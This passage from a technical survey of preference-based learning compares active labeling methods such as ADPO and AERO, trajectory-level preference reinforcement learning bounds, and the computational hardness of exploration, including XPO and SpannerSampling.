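The multiple-choice average covers three tests of reasoning and truthfulness. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades written answers out of ten. The AlpacaEval figure is the length-corrected percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates above its own reference answers.

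ADPO used 74% fewer labels on the larger dataset and 46% fewer on the smaller one. On Zephyr-Beta, it scored higher on multiple choice but slightly lower on both tests of written answers, which are closer to what preference training is for. Over three quarters of its multiple-choice lead came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

A version of ADPO that ignored the pairs the model was confident about scored 62.90 on multiple choice with 34,000 labels, almost the same as DPO with 62,000. The extra three points therefore came from the labels the model made itself. The halved label count is also weak evidence for selection. DPO's own scores had almost stopped rising after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the test, so a random half of the dataset might have done as well.

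ADPO's multiple-choice average was not very sensitive to the threshold γ. It stayed between 65.6 and 65.9 with γ at 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, while the number of labels used rose from 13,000 to 16,000 and then 21,000. Ji and colleagues note that their theory does not cover ADPO.

### AERO

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, measure uncertainty by disagreement between reward models. Their method, Adaptive Ensemble-disagreement Routing for Oracle feedback, trains the policy online on batches of 128 prompts. It uses an ensemble of 20 small reward networks on top of a shared text encoder, at a computational cost that ADPO avoids. An "oracle" supplies the purchased labels. In each batch, AERO proceeds as follows:

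1. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and every ensemble member votes for its favourite.
2. The learner computes the vote entropy, −Σ v ln v, where v is each response's share of the votes. A unanimous vote scores 0, a 17–3 split 0.42 and an even split between two responses 0.69.
3. An automatic threshold divides the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement.
4. For a high-disagreement prompt, the learner takes the favourite of one randomly chosen member and pairs it with the response whose reward difference from it the members dispute most. The oracle labels this pair.
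5. For a low-disagreement prompt, the learner takes the pair with the most confident average prediction and labels it itself.
6. The policy trains on both kinds of label with DPO, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's.

The threshold comes from Otsu's method, a technique for separating the dark and light parts of an image. It picks the cut that maximises w₀w₁(u₀ − u₁)², where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts on each side of it and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, the cut falls between 0.2 and 0.9.

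AERO also discards pairs that its ensemble members predict to be close to a tie, with predictions between roughly 29% and 71%. It would drop the paraphrase pair, which ADPO sends to a person. For the first eight batches, AERO sends every prompt to the oracle because a newly initialised ensemble's votes carry little information.

The main comparison is with SEA, from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, which also explores with an ensemble and labels some pairs itself. The table gives each method's final AlpacaEval score, with the number of oracle labels in brackets.

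| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.47 (38,400) | 44.36 (27,300) | 44.39 (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.85 (64,000) | 14.23 (45,300) | 15.32 (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.81 (64,000) | 11.54 (45,300) | 11.71 (27,300) |

On the 8B model, AERO matched SEA with a third fewer labels, but Singhal and colleagues ran each method only once at that size. The same 8B models scored similarly on Arena-Hard, another test of written answers. After a correction for style, AERO scored 17.2, online DPO 17.7 and the untrained starting model 17.0. The clearest gain was on Qwen, where AERO's lead over SEA was about 2.5 times its standard error across three runs. On the 1B model, AERO's lead of 0.17 was well within the noise, and Singhal and colleagues do not claim that either method was better.

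A control experiment on the 1B model tested whether the choice of prompts matters by replacing AERO's vote-based split with a random one that sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle. Everything else stayed the same, including the self-made labels. ADPO had no such control. AERO had the higher average win rate at every label count, and it did better overall in all three pairs of runs. But if the split made no difference, AERO would still win all three pairs by chance one time in eight.

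Other runs suggest that the automatic threshold sends too many prompts to the oracle. When the learner sent a fixed 15% of prompts, chosen for the highest vote entropy, it won 66.2% of comparisons with the starting model after 10,400 labels. AERO's three runs reached 63.8% to 64.6% with about 27,000 labels. Sending a fixed 65% took 39,800 labels and reached 66.8%. Each fixed share had only one run, so the small differences in win rate mean little, but using nearly four times as many labels had hardly any visible effect.

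Otsu's method compares each prompt only with others in the same batch, so it always sends some to the oracle, however well the ensemble has learned. AERO's label count therefore keeps growing with the number of prompts. On the 1B model, AERO used about 54 labels per batch from the 100th batch to the 500th. APPO eventually stops asking questions because its threshold is absolute.

All the labels AERO requested came from a reward model that always prefers the response with the higher score. These labels have no noise, so one is enough to settle even a near-tie. Settling a pair on which people split 60–40 takes about 65 human labels. The same reward model also determined the win rates against the starting model, but not the AlpacaEval scores.

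### Confident mistakes

Both methods train on many wrong labels. Late in training, ADPO had labeled 43,904 pairs itself, and 76% of these labels matched the stored answers. The other 10,416, about a sixth of the whole dataset, were wrong. With a threshold of 1.3, the policy gives its chosen winner at least a 79% chance, so 76% accuracy means it was overconfident. In a separate audit of AERO, Singhal and colleagues sent 6,381 self-labeled pairs to the oracle, which agreed with 76.4% of the labels.

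InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other about as often, but this disagreement partly averages out over many labels. A model's errors tend to repeat, because a policy that overrates long answers will consistently label them as winners. AERO makes overconfidence more likely by self-labeling the pair with the most confident prediction. Twenty responses form 190 pairs, and the ensemble has often overestimated the margin of the most confident one.

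Self-made labels distort training even when they are correct. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, and the policy also predicts 80%. Under DPO, a label for A raises the predicted margin with strength 0.2, and a label for B lowers it with strength 0.8. Human labels would leave the prediction unchanged on average, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. A self-made label always favours A, so every update pushes the prediction closer to 100%.

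Under ADPO this can become a loop, because when the policy is confident in the wrong label for a pair, no label is requested, and training on its own label makes it more confident. AERO breaks part of the loop by training the ensemble only on the oracle's labels. If 18 of the 20 members chose one label and all 20 then trained on it, the disagreement would disappear without any new evidence. In AERO, the average vote entropy stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 throughout training, so the members continued to disagree.

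This doesn't help when the members, which share a text encoder, all make the same mistake. The wrong labels still reach the policy, which then produces more of the responses the ensemble overrates. A random check of 300 skipped pairs, like the one suggested earlier for confident predictions, would measure an error rate near 24% to within about five percentage points. It would use about 1% as many labels as AERO did on the 1B model.

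Another approach is to train on probabilities instead of declared winners. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses human labels for selected comparisons and an AI model's predicted probabilities to supervise DPO on the rest. If the model predicts an 80% chance that response A is preferred to response B, the effect is like training on labels split four to one in favour of A, and the comparison stops changing the policy once the policy also predicts 80%. This removes the drift towards certainty, but a 95% prediction for the wrong response misleads the policy almost as much as a wrong label.

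## What changes when people compare whole sequences of actions?

A software agent that fixes a bug reads files, runs tests, edits code and reacts to the results. A person can often say which of two complete attempts went better without grading every action. Theorists model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. In each of H steps, the agent observes a state, such as the latest error message, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities the agent does not know at first. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their total rewards.

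If the reward is linear, a trajectory's features are the sum of the features of its steps, so the learner can fit the weights by logistic regression as before. However, it can only query trajectories that the agent has produced. Suppose an error message appears in one attempt in a hundred, and each attempt takes 20 steps. To compare two ways of handling the error, the agent needs about 200 attempts, or 4,000 steps, for a single human label.

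Long trajectories can also make the answers more predictable. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H, and κ is roughly e^H, or about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20.

### Environment steps against labels

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) count environment steps and comparisons separately. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, it compares actions by having the agent take each one and then follow the best policy found so far. The agent learns to reach that state by training on an artificial reward for getting there, which requires no human feedback.

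One version of the algorithm aims for the same accuracy at every state that matters, even if the agent rarely gets there. The other makes the same number of attempts for every state and accepts less accurate choices at states that are hard to reach. With S states, A actions and total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the orders of growth, leaving out logarithms, are:

| Version | Comparisons | Environment steps |
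|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε |
| Same number of attempts | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε |

For 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.01, the first version needs 25 million comparisons and 260 billion steps, while the second needs 100 million comparisons and about 10 billion steps. The first version therefore takes about 3,300 extra steps for each comparison it saves, which is worthwhile in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

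The trade-off between comparisons and steps matters only when ε is below about 1/S. For larger ε, the last term dominates the step count in both versions, so the first version saves comparisons with almost no extra steps.

Both versions compare policies by how often their trajectories win, which can favor a policy with a lower average reward. Xu and colleagues give an example in which one policy earns a reward of 1 in 10% of its attempts and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a labeler who always picks the higher total would prefer it only 10% of the time. With Bradley-Terry noise, it would win 52% of comparisons, because labelers usually prefer it when it earns 1 and choose almost evenly when it earns 0. The guarantee therefore requires the better policy to win more often, by an amount proportional to its lead in average reward.

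### Exploring with random draws

Many earlier algorithms explored by optimism, choosing the policy with the highest value under any plausible reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 95 trillion policies that assign one action to each state. Dynamic programming normally avoids checking them all by working backwards one step at a time, but it needs a separate reward for each step, and the uncertainty about a whole trajectory does not split into a separate term for each step.

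Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, replace the search with random noise. Each round of their main algorithm has four parts:

1. The learner fits reward weights to the labels so far and adds random noise, with more noise in directions that the labels cover poorly.
2. It works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action, adding noise again.
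3. The agent runs the policy that looks best under these noisy estimates, and also runs the previous round's policy. This produces two trajectories.
4. The learner draws pairs of reward functions from the noisy distribution in part 1 and measures how much they disagree, on average, about the margin between the trajectories. It requests a label only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold u.

The noise causes exploration because some draws overrate unfamiliar actions, which the agent then tries. Using the previous policy for the second trajectory helps avoid comparing two nearly identical trajectories once the policy is almost deterministic.

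For a linear reward, the average disagreement is about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the sampled margin. The query rule is therefore close to APPO's uncertainty threshold, and it too can select pairs for labeling when the winner is already clear.

Over T rounds, and leaving out logarithms, Wu and Sun prove bounds of order

- u√d × T + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ for regret, and
- d⁴γ⁴/u² for the number of labels.

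Here γ = √(κ + B²), where B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector. Lowering the threshold u reduces regret but requires more labels. Setting u = T^(−b), with b between 0 and ½, gives regret of order T^(1−b) and a label count of order T^(2b). The table shows these powers for a million rounds and leaves out the other factors.

| b | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
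| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing regret tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. No algorithm can improve on these powers of T in the worst case, because *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* gives a lower bound that rules it out even for single-step problems. APPO's guarantee avoids this limit by assuming a clear gap.

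The other factors in the regret bound are so large that, with ten features, ten steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, the last term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until T reaches about 10¹⁹. Wu and Sun also give a version for non-linear models that draws both the reward and the environment's behaviour from a posterior. It has the same trade-off in T, with regret and the number of labels averaged over the problems the learner considers possible.

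### Exploring first and asking later

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates exploration from labeling, so people do not have to be available while the agent explores. The agent first learns how the environment behaves. The learner then picks pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs cover poorly, and the agent runs each pair once. People label the trajectory pairs in one batch after all the runs are finished. The learner then fits the reward and computes a policy.

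Leaving out factors for the number of steps and the size of the features, this takes

- (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs, but
- only κ²d²/ε² labels.

An earlier algorithm needed a label for every trajectory pair. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 reward features, margins of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10 billion trajectory pairs and about 260,000 labels. The omitted factors grow as H⁵, so the real guarantee is much weaker, but the number of labels does not depend on the number of states. Learning how the environment responds to actions takes many attempts but no human judgement.

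The learner can also reuse the same trajectories to learn several different rewards. But it cannot use early answers to concentrate on promising behaviour, so people may spend much of their time comparing obviously bad attempts. Wu and Sun also object that no practical method is known for finding the policy pairs, even when there are few states.

Zhan and colleagues avoid the exponential growth of κ with total reward by having a person compare two actions in the same state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. In a 20-step task where one wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 2 units, κ falls from 485 million to about 10. But the person has to predict how the rest of the task would go, which may be much harder than comparing two finished attempts.

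Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, also explore first, but their teacher labels a single action in a single state as good or bad instead of making comparisons. The labels are noisy. The true reward is 1 if the teacher would answer "good" more than half the time, and 0 otherwise.

The method needs on the order of H × D²/Δ² labels, where D measures the complexity of the teacher's responses and is roughly d in the linear case. Δ is the smallest distance between the probability of a "good" answer and 50%, so if the teacher is right at least 80% of the time on every question, Δ is at least 0.3. The label count does not depend on ε, because once the learner has determined which side of 50% each probability is on, it has the exact rewards, and any further improvement in the policy comes from exploring the environment.

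Kong and Yang tested this on a simulated task with two steps, 20 states and five features, averaging the results over 100 trials. With Δ = 0.05, their method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while random selection from the same exploration data needed about 200. Coming within 0.01 took about 150 labels and 2,000 environment steps.

The bound gives 20,000 labels for this task even without its constants, so the simulated problem was far easier than the worst case. If the teacher answers correctly 55% of the time on a single state and action, determining the correct answer with 95% confidence would take about 270 repeated labels. The method used fewer than that in total, presumably because most cases were clearer, labels on one case also informed others, and some mistakes had little effect. The simulation is good evidence that selection can reduce the number of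 labels when the features are known and the model is correct. It provides little evidence about trajectory comparisons, which do not show which action made a trajectory worse.

### How many rounds of labeling?

Both explore-first methods need only one round of labeling. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the learner occasionally adapts to the answers it receives. It explores with randomly drawn reward weights, as in Wu and Sun's method, and collects trajectory pairs without requesting labels. When labeling all the unlabeled pairs would multiply the determinant of the information matrix by more than 1 + C, it prepares a batch of queries.

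The learner fills the batch greedily by D-optimal design and stops once the chosen labels would provide as much information as labeling every collected pair once. People can label the whole batch in parallel. The learner then refits the reward and continues.

If the feature difference between two trajectories has length at most 1, the number of rounds is at most about

d/ln(1 + C) × ln(1 + T/d),

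where T is the number of trajectory pairs. With ten features and C = 1, this gives 100 rounds for 10,000 pairs and 166 for a million. A vendor that delivers labels once a week would need almost two years for 100 rounds. Raising C to 1,000 reduces the limit to ten rounds, but makes the regret bound about 22 times larger. With 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs, the limit at C = 1 is about 7,300 rounds, so the theorem hardly guarantees any batching at that size.

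The regret bound is of order √(κd³T). The lower bound on Wu and Sun's trade-off also applies here, so the design step does not guarantee a saving in the worst case, though it can still help on easier problems. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested three versions of their method on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with labels computed from the simulator's own reward. All three performed about as well as ordinary training on the true reward. Each used at most 150 comparisons, and the version with optimal design used the fewest, while ordinary training used about 4.9 million reward values. The preference-based learner did not save environment steps in the same way, because it ran 30 updates of policy training in each of its 30 iterations.

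### Conversations and software agents

In a conversation, an early question may annoy the user but lead to a much better answer later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) has people compare whole conversations because ratings of single turns can miss such effects. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes several versions of DPO that train on entire dialogues or agent trajectories. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that a preference between two trajectories gives only coarse guidance about the individual steps.

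Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that learning from a fixed dataset with one noisy score per trajectory takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, where H is the number of steps and ε is the target error. This holds if the data cover good behaviour well, and no method can do better in the worst case. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε², so a 50-step task could need 50 times as many trajectories when only whole trajectories are scored. But with per-step rewards each trajectory carries H labels, so if a method can reach that lower bound, both approaches use about H⁴/ε² labels in total. Scoring whole trajectories would then require more environment steps but no more human answers.

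For Bradley-Terry comparisons, Ren and Xie prove the same growth with H, up to constants that depend on the range of total rewards. These constants may hide the exponential growth of κ.

The result changes if an attempt succeeds only when every step is right, as in a long calculation. Ren and Xie prove that for a task with H steps, a learner with only success-or-failure labels may need at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to get within 1/8 of the best success rate. That is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 281 trillion for 50. In the hard case, almost every attempt fails, and a failure does not show which step went wrong. Comparisons would hardly help, since nearly every pair would be two failures. Good-or-bad labels on single steps, like those of Kong and Yang's teacher, would avoid this problem.

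*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar divide when the agent can explore. Under some conditions, feedback on whole trajectories is as good as feedback on each step, but on other problems there is a fundamental gap between the two.

Coverage also becomes harder to judge in long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares language-model agents before and after reinforcement learning. Under the base model, individual actions from the two agents are about equally likely, but the trained agent's whole trajectories are much less likely than the untrained agent's. Among trajectories of similar length, the cumulative log-likelihood ratio differed by 185.9 (a factor of about 10⁸¹ in the likelihood ratio) on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 805.8 on BFCL, a test of tool use.

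A pool of base-model attempts would therefore almost never contain the trained agent's exact trajectories, however many pairs people label. Coverage can be much better when measured by features, because many trajectories do the same thing in slightly different ways. Even so, the figures are a reason to collect comparisons online for long tasks.

Long trajectories are also harder to label. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several older open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were poor at choosing the better of two paths through a simple grid, mainly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1, which could run code to count the visits, labeled all 100 test pairs correctly. People face a similar difficulty when comparing two 50-step attempts, which takes them far longer than comparing two short answers. Query complexity counts either comparison as one query, so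 a method that needs fewer but longer comparisons may save no labeling time.

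## Can data-efficient exploration be computed efficiently?

Active Preference Optimization, Das and colleagues' method, scores every pair of responses to every prompt before it requests a label. This is easy when each prompt has ten candidate responses. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can generate 10²⁵⁰ different responses of 50 tokens, and no learner can score them all. Many theorems about how many labels a learner needs assume it has unlimited computation.

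### Counting samples as well as feedback

Foster and colleagues, who count samples from the model separately from requests for feedback, use the number of samples as their measure of computation. Their policies have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ base-model probability of y × e^(θᵀφ(x,y)/β),

where φ(x,y) is a list of d features of the response and θ is a list of d weights. With all weights at zero, this is the base model. If the reward is linear and θ holds its true weights, this is the best policy under the KL-regularised objective. In a language model, changing θ corresponds to retraining only the last layer.

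The learner can give the model a prompt and receive one response with its features. The weaker form of access lets it sample only from the base model, while the stronger form lets it sample from π_θ for any θ it chooses. In both cases, the learner sees a response's features only after drawing it, so it cannot search the space of responses without sampling.

Each piece of feedback in this framework is a noisy rating of one response. The learner can use comparisons instead if it fits the weights by logistic regression rather than least squares. For rewards with range R, using comparisons multiplies the upper bound on the number of feedback requests by about e^R. This factor is the penalty for lopsided pairs that κ measures.

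The framework's main impossibility result also holds when the learner receives comparisons instead of ratings. Comparisons cannot make the problem easier, because the framework's ratings contain no noise and a learner that receives them could simulate any comparison by looking up both ratings and flipping a suitably weighted coin.

### Online DPO has cheap steps but may need many labels

Online DPO draws two responses per round and requests feedback on both, so it needs no more samples than ratings. The trouble is how many ratings it may need. Building on the lower bound of Xie and colleagues, Foster and colleagues put the number at the order of

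min(C, e^(R/β)),

where C is the coverage coefficient and e^(R/β) is the limit that regularisation places on it. With R/β = 10, that limit is about 22,000.

In the two-response problem that Xie and colleagues use, both sampled responses are the common one in nearly every round, so the labeler compares that response with itself. Every policy predicts a margin of zero for this comparison, so the learner gets no information from the labeler's answer.

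The formula gives only an order of magnitude. At β = 0.05 and R = 1, e^(R/β) is 485 million, but Xie and colleagues' explicit bound guarantees failure for only the first six comparisons.

This lower bound may seem to contradict *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, whose greedy learner has regret that grows only as log T. But the two results describe different kinds of growth. The logarithm describes what happens as rounds accumulate at a fixed β, while the lower bound describes what happens as β shrinks. For general preferences, which need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the regret bound is of order

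e^(1/β) × d × ln(NT/δ),

where d is here the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate preference functions. At β = 0.05, the first factor is again 485 million. A learner loses at most about one unit of reward per round, so even with d = N = 1 and the constants left out, the bound allows the maximum loss in every round until T reaches about 11 billion. A greedy learner could miss the best response throughout that time without violating the theorem.

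### XPO needs fewer labels but has a harder objective

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, adds one term to online DPO. In each round, a labeler compares a response from the current policy with one from the base model. The next policy is the one that minimises

DPO loss + α × Σ log π(y′),

where the sum runs over the base-model responses y′ from all earlier rounds and α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term rewards policies that make typical base-model responses less likely.

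The effect is a form of optimism. In the earlier example, the base model produces one excellent response in 10,000 draws. If no labeler has seen that response yet, two candidate reward functions fit the labels equally well. One gives every response a reward of 0, and the other gives the rare response a reward of 1. The best policy for the first candidate is the base model itself. With β = 0.1, the best policy for the second produces the rare response 69% of the time, which makes the ordinary responses much less likely. The bonus favours the second candidate, so the next policy will probably produce the rare response.

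If the guess is wrong, the next few labels contradict it, and the learner moves on to another candidate. The number of features, d, limits how many independent guesses the learner has to rule out. For linear rewards, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² ratings, no matter how rarely the base model produces the best response. If the labels are comparisons instead of ratings, the factor e^R applies again.

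This guarantee assumes that the learner finds the global minimum of the objective. For the policies in this framework, the DPO loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can minimize it. The bonus is concave, so the sum of the two can have several local minima. Foster and colleagues knew of no method that finds the lowest one in polynomial time, even when there are few possible responses.

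In a preliminary experiment in 2024, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched several DPO variants while using significantly fewer comparisons. So ordinary gradient training can be good enough in practice, but the d²/ε² guarantee does not apply to whichever local minimum it reaches.

### A response that only sampling can find

Some of the computation is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2.1, using an example with one prompt and Y possible responses. One hidden response has a reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0. The base model almost always gives the same zero-reward response, gives the hidden response with a small probability p, and never gives any of the rest. The hidden response's feature vector equals the true weights θ*, a random direction in d dimensions, and every other response's feature vector is zero.

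The learner has three ways to look for the hidden response:

- It can request ratings on responses at random. Each request succeeds with a probability of about 1/Y, which is hopeless if Y is 10²⁵⁰.
- It can guess weights θ and sample from π_θ. Unless the guess points at least slightly towards θ*, this raises the probability of the hidden response by at most a factor of e. A random guess points far enough in the right direction with a probability of at most e^(−β²d/2).
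- It can sample from the base model, which takes about 1/p draws.

Any learner that solves all such problems therefore needs either at least Y/8 ratings or a number of samples of order

min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C).

For β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the first two terms are each about 22,000. If the learner can sample only from the base model, the first term disappears because the learner can no longer guess weights.

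Once the hidden response appears, a single rating confirms that it is good, so the problem needs almost no feedback. But every algorithm in the framework must still draw the samples needed to find that response. A base model that already produces good responses fairly often therefore reduces computation in a way that clever exploration cannot.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees responses and features but not probabilities, whereas developers can usually read the probabilities that their own models compute. With exact probabilities, the learner in this construction could recover the hidden direction θ* from about d measurements, because a small change to one weight shifts the probability of the common response by an amount that depends on the matching entry of θ*. Probabilities from the base model alone would not help, because they do not depend on θ*. Foster and colleagues acknowledge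 that probabilities may carry more information than features, and they leave a lower bound for that case open.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose label count does not grow with the coverage coefficient and whose running time is polynomial in it. A "spanner" here is a small set of rated pairs whose feature differences cover the directions that matter. The algorithm first builds the spanner:

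1. The learner takes a prompt and draws many pairs of responses from the base model.
2. For each pair, it computes APPO's measure of uncertainty, √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), with Σ built from the pairs it has already had rated.
3. It requests feedback on the first pair whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold ν, and then moves on to the next prompt. If no pair exceeds the threshold, it requests nothing for that prompt.

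It then explores with what it has learned:

4. The learner fits reward weights to all the feedback so far.
5. For a new prompt, it draws one response from the base model and another from a modified version of the policy that those weights imply.
6. It requests feedback on both responses and returns to step 4.

The first phase uses few labels for the same reason that APPO eventually stops requesting them. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner requests feedback on at most about d/ν² pairs, no matter how many it draws.

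Drawing more pairs makes the spanner more complete. If C is limited, a direction that matters to the target policy cannot be too rare among base-model responses. The probability that the target policy's response falls outside the covered directions contains a term proportional to C divided by the number of pairs per prompt. Doubling the number of pairs halves this term, which takes more computation but no extra labels.

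In step 5, the learner uses rejection sampling. It draws responses from the base model and keeps each with probability proportional to e^(estimated reward/β). In the one-in-10,000 example at β = 0.1, it would keep every excellent response and one in 22,000 ordinary responses. It would need about 6,900 draws for each response it keeps, which matches the coverage coefficient, and 69% of the kept responses would be excellent.

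An early reward estimate can be badly wrong about unfamiliar responses, and following it could require far more draws than C. The modified policy avoids this by truncating the estimate. If a response differs from the base-model response in a direction the spanner does not cover, the learner treats the two as equally good. In covered directions, the threshold ν keeps the error in the estimated margin below about β, so the error changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e.

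Leaving out logarithms, the algorithm needs on the order of

- R²d²/(β × min(ε, β)) ratings, and
- C × (R²/β²) × (number of ratings)² samples.

The table gives these numbers for two cases, both with ten features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01. The cases differ in β and in how often the base model produces the one excellent response.

| | β = 0.1, once in 10,000 draws | β = 0.05, once in 100 million draws |
|---|---|---|
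| Coverage coefficient | 6,900 | 83 million |
| Online DPO, ratings (lower bound) | 6,900 | 83 million |
| XPO, ratings (upper bound) | 1 million | 1 million |
| SpannerSampling, ratings (upper bound) | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| SpannerSampling, samples (upper bound) | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

In the first case, the theory does not show that active exploration saves anything, because online DPO's lower bound is below the upper bounds of the other two methods. In the second, SpannerSampling needs 200,000 ratings instead of tens of millions, but it samples about 200 trillion times as many responses as a full run of the Google DeepMind experiment, which used 6.4 million.

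The learner draws nearly all of these samples in the first phase, when it searches each of millions of prompts for directions it may have missed. The bound is probably far more than needed, since the excellent response should appear about once in every 100 million draws. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis or algorithm could reduce the count.

Running the finished policy also takes a lot of computation, since every answer again requires rejection sampling. With C = 6,900 and 10,000 exploration rounds, the algorithm's constants allow up to 35 million draws for one answer. A developer could instead train an ordinary policy to imitate the answers, which requires no further labels.

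The guarantees hold only for fixed features. Foster and colleagues expect that the general idea of using extra samples to find representative responses will work for other models, but they do not know how to define a suitable spanner for a transformer whose features change during training.

### Exploring token by token

The coverage coefficient compares the probabilities of whole responses, which can make a good response look much harder to find than it is. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and the target policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose each of them. The coverage coefficient is then at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, although no single token is hard to find.

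MultiTurnSpannerSampling, a second algorithm from Foster and colleagues, explores from partial responses. It works from the last token to the first. At each position, it collects partial responses whose features point in new directions and uses them to estimate weights for choosing the next token. The learner must be able to restart generation from any partial response, which is simple with text.

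The number of samples is then polynomial in the largest probability ratio for a single token, which is 2 in the example. The same method works if each step is a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

This improvement depends on the strong assumption that the best policy chooses each token by a linear rule of the same form as π_θ. The features of an unfinished response must therefore indicate how well it can turn out. A reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee this. The assumption is hardest to justify for tasks like the one Ren and Xie analyse, in which an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the number of samples grows much faster with the other quantities than it does for SpannerSampling.

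### A hardness theorem that lost its assumption

SpannerSampling draws many responses and filters them before it requests feedback, while Online DPO and XPO request feedback on the responses their trained policies generate. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm "proper" if every response it sends for feedback comes directly from some policy π_θ. Changing the training loss can change which π_θ the learner uses, but the algorithm remains proper.

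In 2025, Foster and colleagues proved (Theorem 4.1) that no proper algorithm can be efficient in both feedback and computation if a well-known conjecture holds. An algorithm is efficient in feedback if the number of ratings it needs is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It is efficient in computation if its running time is polynomial in those quantities and e^(1/β). SpannerSampling meets both limits.

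The proof turns a logic puzzle into an exploration problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to d variables so that as many clauses as possible are satisfied, where each clause requires up to k variables to take particular values. In the exploration problem, each clause becomes a response, and the hidden reward weights encode the best assignment. There is also a worthless null response, which the base model almost always gives.

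A policy π_θ produces a non-null response with noticeable probability only if the signs of its weights satisfy many clauses. A proper learner must therefore find such weights before it can explore. SpannerSampling avoids this difficulty because it can sample from the base model until a non-null response appears by chance.

The conjecture is the randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which is an OR of three variables or their negations. The original hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above 0. The randomised version extends this to algorithms that make random choices.

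The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, the core of which an internal Claude model found independently. Both results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook reported another in late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

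Anthropic's algorithm is deterministic. A deterministic algorithm is a randomised algorithm that doesn't use its random bits, so the randomised hypothesis is false too. Foster and colleagues measure a formula by its number of clauses rather than its number of variables, but this makes no difference, because n clauses contain at most 3n variables.

Their theorem is still valid as a conditional statement, but its condition is false, so it no longer rules anything out, though its conclusion may still be true. Fortnow makes the same point on Computational Complexity about the many other results that relied on the hypothesis. It is now an open question whether a proper algorithm can be efficient in both feedback and computation. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not settle this or provide an efficient way to minimise XPO's objective.

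A weaker assumption may be enough to restore the theorem, namely that no randomised algorithm can solve 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time. In the proof, k grows in proportion to log d, and β shrinks roughly as 1/log³ d. The allowed running time, which is polynomial in e^(1/β), is then about 2^O(log³ d). An efficient proper algorithm would therefore solve the puzzle in quasi-polynomial time, which is far less than exponential.

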